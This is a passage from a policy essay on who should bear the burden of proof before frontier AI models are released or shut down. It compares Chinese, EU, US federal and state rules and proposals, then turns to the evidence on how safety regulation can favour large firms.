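Adding a judge therefore does not always make a law more cautious. If officials need a court's consent to stop a model, the court protects developers from false alarms but makes false clearances more likely.

### China's approval before launch

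China comes closest to requiring proof of safety before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Under Article 17, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The authorities treat most public chatbots this way. Filing is formally a weaker requirement than licensing, but officials test the service themselves and can decline to accept the filing, so a service stays off the market while they have unresolved doubts about it.

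A 2024 technical document (TC260-003) also sets a numerical standard of proof. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Few Western proposals set a numerical limit on such mistaken refusals. A national standard developed from this document took effect in November 2025.

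The rule has not amounted to a ban, because Chinese regulators had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. But the first risk on the list is content that violates "core socialist values", and most of the others concern what a chatbot says, so a model could pass even if it were able to carry out a cyberattack. The Measures also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so they would not have covered anything like the July attack on Hugging Face. China's experience shows that a government can run prior approval on a large scale, and that officials can use a safety test to control speech.

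### Enforcement in the EU

The EU's AI Act does not require approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce their systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, test models, and require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

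If a test is inconclusive, the provider may release the model unless its own criteria, such as those it wrote under the Code of Practice, forbid release. The Commission can require safety measures once its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, so it needs some evidence of danger.

However, the Commission can penalise a provider for inadequate testing even if nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. A provider could therefore face a penalty if its evidence was inconclusive because it did little testing, but would probably keep its model on the market if the evidence was still inconclusive after thorough testing.

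### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to report on each new frontier model. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers incidents that kill at least 50 people, involve chemical or biological weapons, or cause more than $1 billion in losses through theft or damage. A developer that has published an unclear result may still release the model, unless it has committed to waiting in its framework. It may also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

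*Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the best reason for starting with disclosure. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would produce evidence for a better law later. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules.

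California has since added two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The article does not describe either law as requiring models to pass an audit before release. The state would need further legislation both to make audits compulsory and to settle what happens if an auditor cannot reach a conclusion.

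New York's legislature originally went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even that version would probably have required the state to prove the risk in court. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, defended it in a commentary, arguing that if such laws failed, a worse law or none would probably follow. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the bill close to SB 53. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

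Jefferson Public Radio describes Illinois' law, SB 315, as similar to California's. Amodei groups it with SB 53 and RAISE as transparency legislation. Going by these descriptions, a developer with inconclusive evidence may proceed under all three laws.

Developers commit to even less under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so each company decides what to do if the evidence is unclear.

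### Hawaii's affirmative proof

The Hawaii State Legislature's *Hawaii Artificial Intelligence Safety and Regulation Act* (2026) has the strongest wording of any American bill. It would adopt the precautionary principle by name and define it to include shifting the burden of proof to innovators, who would have to show that an innovation "does not cause harm". The bill would bar anyone from deploying an AI product without submitting "affirmative proof establishing the product's safety" to a new state office.

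That clause is headed "prior written approval required", but it requires only a submission. A developer could send in its test results, decide that they establish safety, and release the product the same day. If the results were inconclusive, the release would arguably be illegal, but nobody would be required to stop it. The attorney general could sue later, but the bill leaves the amount of the fine blank.

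A critic in the libertarian magazine Reason objected that the principle requires inventors to prove that a product will never harm anyone anywhere. That is a fair reading of the bill's definition, but the bill also sets a "higher burden of proof" for higher-risk products, which makes sense only if the proof for other products can fall short of certainty. The drafters seem to have wanted the standard of proof to rise with the danger, but they did not write such a standard into the bill.

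The bill is also too broad, because it covers every AI product and would require proof even from the maker of a spam filter. Supporters have a better argument about timing. State senator Mike Gabbard co-sponsored an earlier version of the bill, and an article written for that version on his website argued that Congress would probably not pass anything aggressive or timely enough, and that states could act faster.

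Hawaii's legislators did not act on it. A committee deferred the earlier version in February 2024, according to LegiScan's *HI SB2572* (2024). The 2026 bill went to committees on 30 January, and LegiList's *SB 2923* (2026) records no later action. On 14 July the governor signed a different bill, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026).

### A compulsory test without a pass mark

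US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a bill that would make government testing compulsory for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Energy Department would have to start an evaluation programme within 90 days. Nobody could deploy a covered system without following the programme's rules for participants, and the penalty would be $1 million a day.

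Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill under which developers would submit their models for testing before release. The right to deploy would depend on taking part in the testing rather than on the result, so a developer that cooperated fully could release its model after an inconclusive test, and probably after a bad one.

The bill would still improve on voluntary testing. It counts publishing a system's weights as deployment, so officials could examine the system before an irreversible release. It would also give Congress evidence about whether a pass mark is feasible, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A critic could reply that developers would face delays while the public received no assurance that the government would keep a dangerous model off the market.

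### Amodei's agency and Hassabis's standards body

Amodei wants to regulate frontier AI as the FAA regulates aircraft. His essay argues that the government should block or reverse a model's release if the model does not meet "high standards of safety". An airliner must be certified before it carries passengers, so on this analogy a developer with inconclusive evidence would have to wait.

Amodei's list of specific powers conflicts with his analogy. Under the list, the government could block a model if it determined, in light of an outside assessment, that the model presents "unacceptable risks" in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. An official who could not tell whether the risks were acceptable could not honestly make that determination, and so could not block the model. Amodei would have to choose between the analogy and the list before the proposal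 could become law.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes giving the decision to an industry-funded body under federal oversight. He bases it on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. At first, developers would voluntarily share models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers would be "required to pass" them.

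In the voluntary stage, an unclear result does not stop a release. In the compulsory stage it probably does, because the model has not passed. The body could change this by defining a pass as the absence of clear danger, so the burden of proof would depend mostly on the test protocol. A law that left the protocol to the body would let it decide how strict the burden is.

Fortune (2026) called the plan politically astute because the Trump administration has repeatedly said it does not want a licensing regime. Hassabis would also wait until the tests were shown to work before requiring anyone to pass them. This would reduce the risk of false alarms from bad tests, but the public would have to rely on companies' goodwill until then. He said in July that he wanted the body operating before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*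 (2026).

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) found that the two men and OpenAI's Sam Altman agree that regulation should focus on the few models that could cause a catastrophe. They disagree about who should make the final decision. Amodei wants it to be a federal agency with the power to block models from its first day.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's own legislative proposals give the government less power than the comparison with aircraft suggests. In one option in the company's June framework, an agency could seek a fine or a ban on further releases if it found any of four violations:

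1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The outside evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

An inconclusive result is not on the list of violations. If an evaluator reports that three more weeks might have settled the question, the agency can act on the third violation. If the evaluator had all the time and access it wanted but still cannot settle the question, the developer may proceed. This option therefore gives developers a reason to cooperate with evaluators, but it leaves the public exposed to the risk that remains after a thorough evaluation.

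Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* summarises an October 2026 Politico report that Anthropic had privately given members of Congress a draft bill. The bill would allow a model to be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing over $1 billion of damage or killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model, even after concluding that the danger was imminent. No other federal agency could act independently.

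The draft appears to require the government to prove imminent danger to a judge, because in American civil cases the party that asks for an injunction normally has to justify it. As reported, a developer with inconclusive evidence would be allowed to proceed. The press accounts do not give the standard of proof the judge would apply, and the final text could change who carries the burden.

A requirement that danger be imminent could matter as much as the burden of proof. A model that taught someone to make a pathogen might lead to an attack a year later. Even if that attack were very likely, it might not count as imminent, and a judge might have to refuse to suspend the model until the attack was close.

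The process could also be slow. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to prepare a case. The peak of the July attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, as long as that reporting window alone. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, but only after someone requests one.

Anthropic told Reuters that the bill represents the proposals in its June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The framework did offer enforcement through the courts as an option. But it also suggested that an agency facing imminent catastrophe might act provisionally, subject to reversal if a court disagreed. The reported draft gives the Commerce Department no such power. The framework also opposed overriding state laws without a rigorous federal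 regime, and the draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The two sides would dispute whether the draft is rigorous enough to justify overriding those rules.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. The draft's defenders can say that a judge's approval would protect every developer from an arbitrary order. Anthropic, which would itself be subject to the law, has particular reason to want that protection because the government suspended two of its models in June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill was still an early, private draft on 5 November and one of several competing proposals.

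### Rival bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Republican and a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. On that description, someone would have to find that a model is dangerous, so an unclear result would not be enough to halt its deployment.

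In June the same two representatives had published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would give auditors a harder task. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a licensed auditor would assess both whether a developer obeyed the law and whether its safety framework was good enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. An auditor who could not tell whether the framework was adequate could not honestly certify it. Inconclusive evidence would then count against the developer, but only if the law also prohibited release without the certificate. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an industry complaint about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

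Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, focuses on emergencies. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would also have to build the means to do so.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted their own bill. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, citing unnamed sources who spoke to Punchbowl, says disagreements with Anthropic put the bill on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. CNA reported in mid-October that Congress had passed no federal AI law and was out of session until after the November elections.

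### California's emergency order

California may act first. On 18 November, Governor Newsom presented recommendations that would let state officials order an immediate shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying Anadolu Agency, describes the trigger as "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order but would have to keep the model off in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passed.

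California's officials would need evidence of danger, just as the Commerce Department would under Anthropic's draft. But while a court considers the case, Anthropic's draft lets the model keep running until a judge stops it, whereas California's plan keeps it off until the danger passes or a judge intervenes. If a model is attacking other companies' servers, whether it runs during the case could matter more than the final judgment.

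Neither emergency power covers an ordinary inconclusive test, because such a result is not compelling evidence. But the California experts also propose state safety standards and compulsory outside testing at every stage from training to deployment. They want the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. An inconclusive audit would block a model's release if the legislature required an auditor to confirm that the model met the standards, but not if it required only that an audit take place. The recommendations have no legal force, and legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December.

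### One result under four schemes

The hypothetical model from earlier succeeded in one of twenty attempted cyberattacks, and the danger line is 10%. Suppose the developer tested honestly and published the result, a qualified evaluator had full access but could not settle the question, and there is no sign that anyone is preparing an attack.

| Scheme | Who judges | What the result amounts to | May the developer release? |
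|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer, under its own framework | Something to disclose | Yes, unless its framework commits it to wait |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | No proof of imminent danger | Yes |
| Hawaii's 2026 bill | The developer first, and a court if the state sues | No affirmative proof of safety | No, but no official has to approve the release first |
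| Hassabis's body, compulsory stage | The standards body | Not a pass, unless the protocol counts it as one | No |

The two refusals assume a demanding standard of proof. Suppose instead that the judge asks only which conclusion is more likely, and that before the test every success rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely. After one success in twenty, the chance that the true rate is at least 10% is

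0.9²¹ + 21 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The model is therefore probably under the line, and the developer wins even if it bears the burden of proof. A second success would raise the chance that the model is over the line to 65%, and the developer would lose. At this standard, one more success matters more than who bears the burden.

If the judge wants to be 75% sure, one success is not enough for either side to prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses. A bill that puts the burden on developers but lets them win on the balance of probabilities may therefore protect the public much less than its supporters expect.

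### Due process and political misuse

People who distrust the government have a strong reason to keep the burden of proof on it. A developer that must prove safety depends on the goodwill of whoever judges the evidence, and an official can always ask for another test. An administration could use that power to delay a company that had criticised it, or to demand changes in what a chatbot says about politics. China's filing rules openly combine safety with control of speech.

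The June suspension of Fable 5 gave both sides an example. The Cato Institute objected that the administration had effectively forced major models to shut down "without any public explanation". Another LawAI commentary called the episode a "de facto licensing regime" and concluded that Congress urgently needed to pass a proper framework. CNA notes that the administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon four months before the suspension. The ban does not show that the suspension was retaliation, but the administration published no reasons from which anyone could rule that out.

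Anthropic's framework contains several safeguards that could work whichever side bears the burden of proof. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, disregard anything unrelated to the evidence about the listed risks, and face a fast appeal. Another option would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, so it could act only on the violations in the framework. That would protect developers from a biased agency, but an agency that noticed a danger the evaluator had missed could do nothing about it.

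Due process does not always require a hearing before the government acts. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that Chicago could seize and destroy spoiled poultry without one, because the owner could sue for damages afterwards. An AI company could similarly contest a shutdown after the event, but a dangerous AI system is harder to identify than rotten meat, which an inspector can see and smell. A wrongful shutdown could also do more harm than the loss of one warehouse's stock, because it could interrupt the work of millions of people who had no part in the dispute.

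Lawmakers have reason to treat release and shutdown differently. Before release, few people depend on the model and delay may produce better evidence, so the developer can reasonably carry the burden of proving safety if the possible harm is catastrophic. After release, the law could let officials shut down a model immediately but require them to justify the order in court within days with evidence of danger.

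The drafter would still have to prevent an unclear result from becoming an indefinite ban. The law could give the judge a deadline and require the judge to state in writing what evidence is missing and what result would be enough. While the developer gathered that evidence, it could offer the model to vetted users under monitoring, if the judge found that this kept the danger small. If the deadline passed without a decision, the hold could continue only with a court's permission. The developer would still lose if it never found the evidence, but it would know what it needed and could challenge a demand that nobody could meet.

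## Limiting the advantage to large firms

A large developer can keep selling its existing models while it gathers the evidence a judge has asked for. A new developer may have nothing else to sell and may run out of money before it has that evidence. A burden of proof can therefore act as an entry barrier, a cost or rule that is harder on new firms than on established ones, and shield large companies from competition even if nobody intended it to.

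### What proof costs a small developer

Much of the work in a safety case costs about the same however many customers the developer has, so it takes a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. A $20 million safety case would take 40% of annual revenue at a firm that earns $50 million a year, but 0.04% at one that earns $50 billion.

The $20 million is only an illustration, but some regulated firms pay more. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 medical device makers, most of them young companies. They spent an average of $24 million to get a moderate-risk device through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and $75 million for a high-risk one.

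A delay can cost a small developer more than preparing the safety case does. If the developer spends $10 million a month on staff and computing and earns nothing until its first release, a three-month hold costs it $30 million. An established developer facing the same hold loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in.

Qualified evaluators are scarce, so a large developer can sign long contracts with the best of them while a small one waits. Investors may also hesitate to fund a small developer. Suppose a model needs $300 million of investment and will earn $500 million if officials clear it and nothing if they don't. The investment makes sense only if the chance of clearance is above 60%. If nobody knows what evidence officials will accept, investors may guess 50% and decline. A large developer can pay for the model out of its profits, and knows from earlier submissions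 what officials want.

A large developer can also send staff to every consultation and standards committee. If a committee adopts that developer's procedures as the standard, the developer complies at almost no extra cost, while its rivals have to rebuild their procedures.

Proof of safety can help a newcomer too. A hospital might trust a famous company without a certificate but need one to trust an unknown company. Rogers notes that some economists expect strict review to build demand and encourage new firms to enter the market. Kierans and colleagues argue that good safety documentation can reduce a developer's exposure to lawsuits and, judging by the nuclear industry, make insurance and finance easier to get. But a small firm has to pay for the evidence before it gets any of these benefits.

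### Drugs after 1962

The longest-running argument about such costs concerns American drug law. Manufacturers already had to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe, Congress also required them to prove that new drugs worked. The same law removed the 180-day limit on the FDA's decisions and gave the agency control over clinical trials.

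Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to estimate what would have happened without these amendments. He fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market and spending on doctors, then used it to predict the number for later years. Companies introduced 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a compound never sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. The model predicted about 41 a year for the later period. He attributed the whole decline to the amendments and estimated that their net cost to patients was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

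A comparison with Britain supported the same conclusion. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61, but 48% fewer from 1966 to 1971.

Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner, disagreed in 1974. He observed that new drugs had become rarer in Europe too, and he thought researchers had temporarily exhausted what they could do with known ideas. The FDA also maintained that important drugs were still arriving at a steady rate. But European governments had tightened their rules after thalidomide, and Peltzman pointed out that American rules could discourage British firms that hoped to sell in the United States.

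Peltzman's model is based on only 15 yearly observations, so its forecast deserves some caution. He also leaves out the amendments' effects on drug safety. He estimates the cost of adding a requirement to prove effectiveness, so his results are of little help in judging whether proof of safety is worth its cost.

Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, used British research productivity as a comparison and found that FDA rules caused "devastating reductions" in the research productivity of smaller American firms. The largest firms apparently gained, because the extra sales from weaker competition more than offset their modest loss of productivity. Critics of a burden of proof for AI predict a similar result.

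Large firms can gain an advantage even when officials don't deliberately favour them. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* examined 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. It traced the large firms' advantage mainly to the FDA's familiarity with frequent applicants and its quicker handling of drugs that were among the first for a disease. An AI agency would similarly be more familiar with a large developer that had already made a dozen submissions than with a start-up making its first.

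Lower barriers can also reduce innovation. *Peltzman Revisited*, by the economist Casey Mulligan, studies what happened when the United States eased its rules for generic drugs, which are copies of existing drugs. More manufacturers entered the market, and prices fell. The paper finds that easier copying discourages the invention of new drugs, but that consumers gained more from the competition than they lost.

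The size of these effects probably does not carry over to frontier AI. According to the Cato Institute, developing a drug took a couple of years before the amendments and most of a decade by the mid-1970s. Most AI evaluations take far less time than a clinical trial. But a patent protects a drug company while it waits, whereas rivals may overtake an AI developer's model during a six-month delay. The finding that small firms suffer most seems more likely to hold, because it depends on fixed costs and experience, which matter in both industries.

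### Lighter review of medical devices

Rogers studied the opposite change. The FDA sometimes moves an established type of device into a lower risk class, and he compared these devices with similar ones whose class stayed the same.

| Change in review | Entry and innovation | Serious adverse events |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest class to middle class | Patent filings and FDA submissions up 140–315%; new entrants up 600% | No statistically significant change |
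| Middle class to lightest class | New entrants up 72%; modest rise in patents | Significant fall |

Innovation increased most among smaller firms with less experience of regulation. Rogers thinks safety improved after the second change partly because manufacturers lost a legal defence based on FDA clearance, so they were more exposed to lawsuits. The improvement was concentrated among larger firms, which cannot escape damages by going bankrupt as easily as small ones can.

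These results come from established devices, and Rogers warns that easing review while people are still discovering how a device fails can raise risk. Frontier models are at that stage, so his study supports relaxing the burden of proof for familiar kinds of model much more strongly than it supports exempting the newest ones.

The economist Ariel Stern found that novel medical devices spend about 34% longer in the approval process than the first product to follow them, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. The delay costs the pioneering firm about 7% of the revenue it expects over the product's lifetime, and smaller firms are less likely to go first. Stern suggests that regulators publish guidance earlier. An AI agency could do this by releasing its tests, or at least a description of them, before the first developer applies.

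### Apps and websites after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, affected far more firms. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the regulation drove out about a third of available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47.2%. They also surveyed 650 German developers, of whom one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

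Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, object that Google was removing outdated apps from its store in 2018. Apple's store saw no comparable drop, although the GDPR applied there too. Kollnig and Binns accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable, but argue that the study could not separate its effect from that of Google's actions. This is a serious objection to the figure of one third, but a weaker one to the survey, in which developers gave their own reasons. Changes to Google's review and search systems might also explain part of the fall in new apps.

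*Privacy and Market Concentration* tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU residents fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted in advertising, which regulators scrutinized most.

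A broader American study, *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size* by Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, found a similar difference between small and large firms. It compared industries over several decades. When restrictions on an industry grew by 10%, employment in its small firms tended to be 0.6% lower, with no such decline in large firms. The result is a correlation, and it averages over all kinds of rules.

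The GDPR covers millions of organisations, including people who earn almost nothing from an app, while a rule limited to frontier models might cover a dozen developers. The app study is therefore better evidence against a bill like Hawaii's, which covers every AI product, than against a frontier rule. The concentration study is more relevant to a frontier rule, because business customers of AI could react as the websites did. A bank that is unsure what the law requires may buy from the best-known developer.

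### The disputed cost of the AI Act

Compliance costs have also been estimated for AI, but only under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Mueller estimated in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that compliance for one such system would cost a small or medium-sized firm up to €400,000. He wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposed law as too restrictive.

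The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), which had helped write the European Commission's supporting study, said he had misreported its numbers. CEPS (2021) had estimated that a new quality management system (the procedures a company uses to control how it builds its products) would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The highest set-up cost plus one year of maintenance comes to €401,400, but a company pays all of that only if it doesn't already have such a system.

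Commission staff thought most AI companies had one, so including the cost would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Mueller answered that the debate depended on what share of AI systems the law would treat as high-risk.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, modelled a company that has €23.2 million in revenue and spends 15% of it on AI research and development. At CEPS's upper figure, the cost would be 1.7% of this company's revenue, but 11.5% of its AI budget. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine estimated higher costs for a firm of 50 workers, at €320,000 to €600,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year afterwards.

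Even the highest of these estimates is a small fraction of $20 million. A frontier safety case may need specialist biologists, test attacks on the model's safeguards and protection against theft by foreign governments, and CEPS did not price any of these. Its argument with Mueller still applies to safety cases, because the added cost of a rule depends on what a company already does. The largest developers already publish safety reports, so requiring one adds little to their costs, while a new developer has to start from nothing.

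### Whether the leading laboratories want the barrier

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. The economic historian Marc Law explains that rules keeping new firms out can raise the profits of existing firms.

Critics see signs that AI rules could favor large firms. The leading laboratories ask for rules they can easily afford, and Hassabis has proposed a standards body that the companies it tests would pay for. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US Federal Communications Commission, told TechCentral that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

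That pattern fits regulatory capture, but legislators may simply be copying what companies already do because nobody has tried anything else. The modest laws also demand so little that they can hardly keep any company out.

Defenders of a frontier rule reply that the cost of training already excludes small firms. If a training run costs $1 billion, a $20 million safety case adds only 2%. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting" the revenue threshold in the company's proposal. WIRED responded that a handful of promising start-ups arguably could.

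The reply also fails for a developer that approaches the frontier cheaply. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 used about $5.6 million of computing. That figure leaves out earlier research and staff, so the model cost much more in total. Still, a $20 million safety case would have cost more than three times as much as the run.

Another reply is that large developers have fought such rules, which would be strange if the rules mainly protected them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, and Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. But the companies may prefer no rule to a protective one. SB 1047 would also have imposed new costs on large developers and given them little protection in return, because it would have exempted nearly every start-up.

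Anthropic's record is mixed evidence on whether large developers support safety rules to gain an advantage. In July 2025, its *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested covering developers with around $100 million in yearly revenue, or around $1 billion in research or capital spending. By June 2026, Anthropic had raised the proposed revenue threshold to $500 million, even though it was proposing stricter duties. A company that wanted to burden its small rivals would have had no reason to raise the threshold. But Anthropic could still gain from a rule that binds competitors of its own size, especially those that spend less on safety.

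Capture therefore seems more likely in the details of a rule than in a company's support for it. If the only acceptable evidence comes from tests that one laboratory designed, a newcomer with a different kind of model may have no way to pass. Leniency towards models already on sale also favours their owners. The EU gave such models two extra years to comply, while a newcomer's model must comply from the day it goes on the market.

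### Developers who publish their weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights will find it harder to prove safety than a company that keeps them on its own servers. It cannot rely on most control arguments, so it has to show that the model could not contribute to a catastrophe even after strangers have retrained it and connected it to new tools. Its claim also has to hold for as long as copies exist, even as methods for drawing out a model's abilities improve every year.

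Some open-weight developers could still meet this burden. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested one method, removing text about dangerous biology from the data before training. The resulting models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through as many as 10,000 further training steps. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and a determined group could train for longer.

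A developer might also argue that its model adds no danger because equally capable weights are already public. That argument is fair as long as someone checks the comparison, but small increases in danger can add up across releases. If each release is allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the last, the fifteenth could be about twice as dangerous as the first.

A strict burden of proof would probably keep the most capable open-weight models off the market, which would hurt competition. Many small companies build on published weights because they cannot afford to train a model or do not want to depend on a large developer. According to TechCentral, Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access instead of technological barriers. Broad access helps defenders find flaws, but it helps less against a biological weapon because human bodies cannot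 be patched like software.

Hassabis's plan would cover both open and closed frontier models, but it would exempt start-ups. A start-up could therefore publish the weights of a dangerous model that a large company would have to submit for testing. An exemption based on the developer's size makes least sense for open releases, because nobody can reverse them. A law could instead exempt a small developer from making a full safety case while it keeps its weights private, but require one before it publishes them.

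### Academic researchers

University researchers seldom sell products that could fund a safety case, and a $20 million safety case would exceed most research grants many times over. They also produce some of the evidence regulators need, by studying how models work internally and looking for hidden behaviour. A rule that required them to prove a model safe before studying its dangers would partly defeat its purpose.

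The AI Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. That works for a model inside a laboratory, but research groups often publish their models. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit laboratory in California, and its partners released Evo 2, which can design DNA sequences. They trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants, but since the weights are public, others can try to retrain it on those genomes.

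An exemption should therefore depend on what researchers do with a model, not on who employs them. A university could study a risky model in a secure facility without first proving it safe, but would need evidence of safety before giving outsiders the weights. Researchers who only test other people's models would need a different protection, such as a right of access, because a nervous developer might otherwise refuse them.

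### How a capable developer slips below a threshold

Most proposals protect small firms by covering only developers above some threshold. Anthropic's framework covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion.

The revenue and spending thresholds limit the burden of a fixed cost on the firms they cover. A $20 million safety case would cost at most 4% of revenue for a firm that meets the revenue threshold, or 2% of the research budget for one that meets the spending threshold. But any single measure misses some capable developers.

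| Measure | Example | How a capable small developer escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | EU: more than 10²⁵ operations | It trains more efficiently or learns from a larger model's answers |
| Capability | EU: the Commission may designate a model as capable as those above the line | It never runs the test that would reveal the ability |
| Number of users | EU: at least 10,000 registered business users, as a sign of market impact | It serves consumers, or publishes weights that need no registration |
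| Revenue | Anthropic: more than $500 million a year | It has investors but no product |
| Research spending | Anthropic: more than $1 billion a year | It starts from weights that someone else paid to train |

DeepSeek-V3 shows how a model can fall below the computing line. Engineers estimate training computation by multiplying six by the number of parameters active at once and by the number of tokens, the pieces of text that the model reads. For V3, this gives

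6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the EU's threshold, yet DeepSeek reported results close to those of the leading American models of the time. Evo 2 used roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, so it would also fall below the threshold.

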